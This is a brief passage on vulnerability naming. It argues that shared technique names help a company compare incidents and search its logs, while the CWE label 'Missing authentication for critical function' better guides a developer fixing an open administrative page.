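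Shared names help the company compare its own incident with a supplier's report or search old logs for the same method. But for an open administrative page, the older CWE label, "Missing authentication for critical function", is often more useful to the developer who has to repair it, because it identifies what to add.
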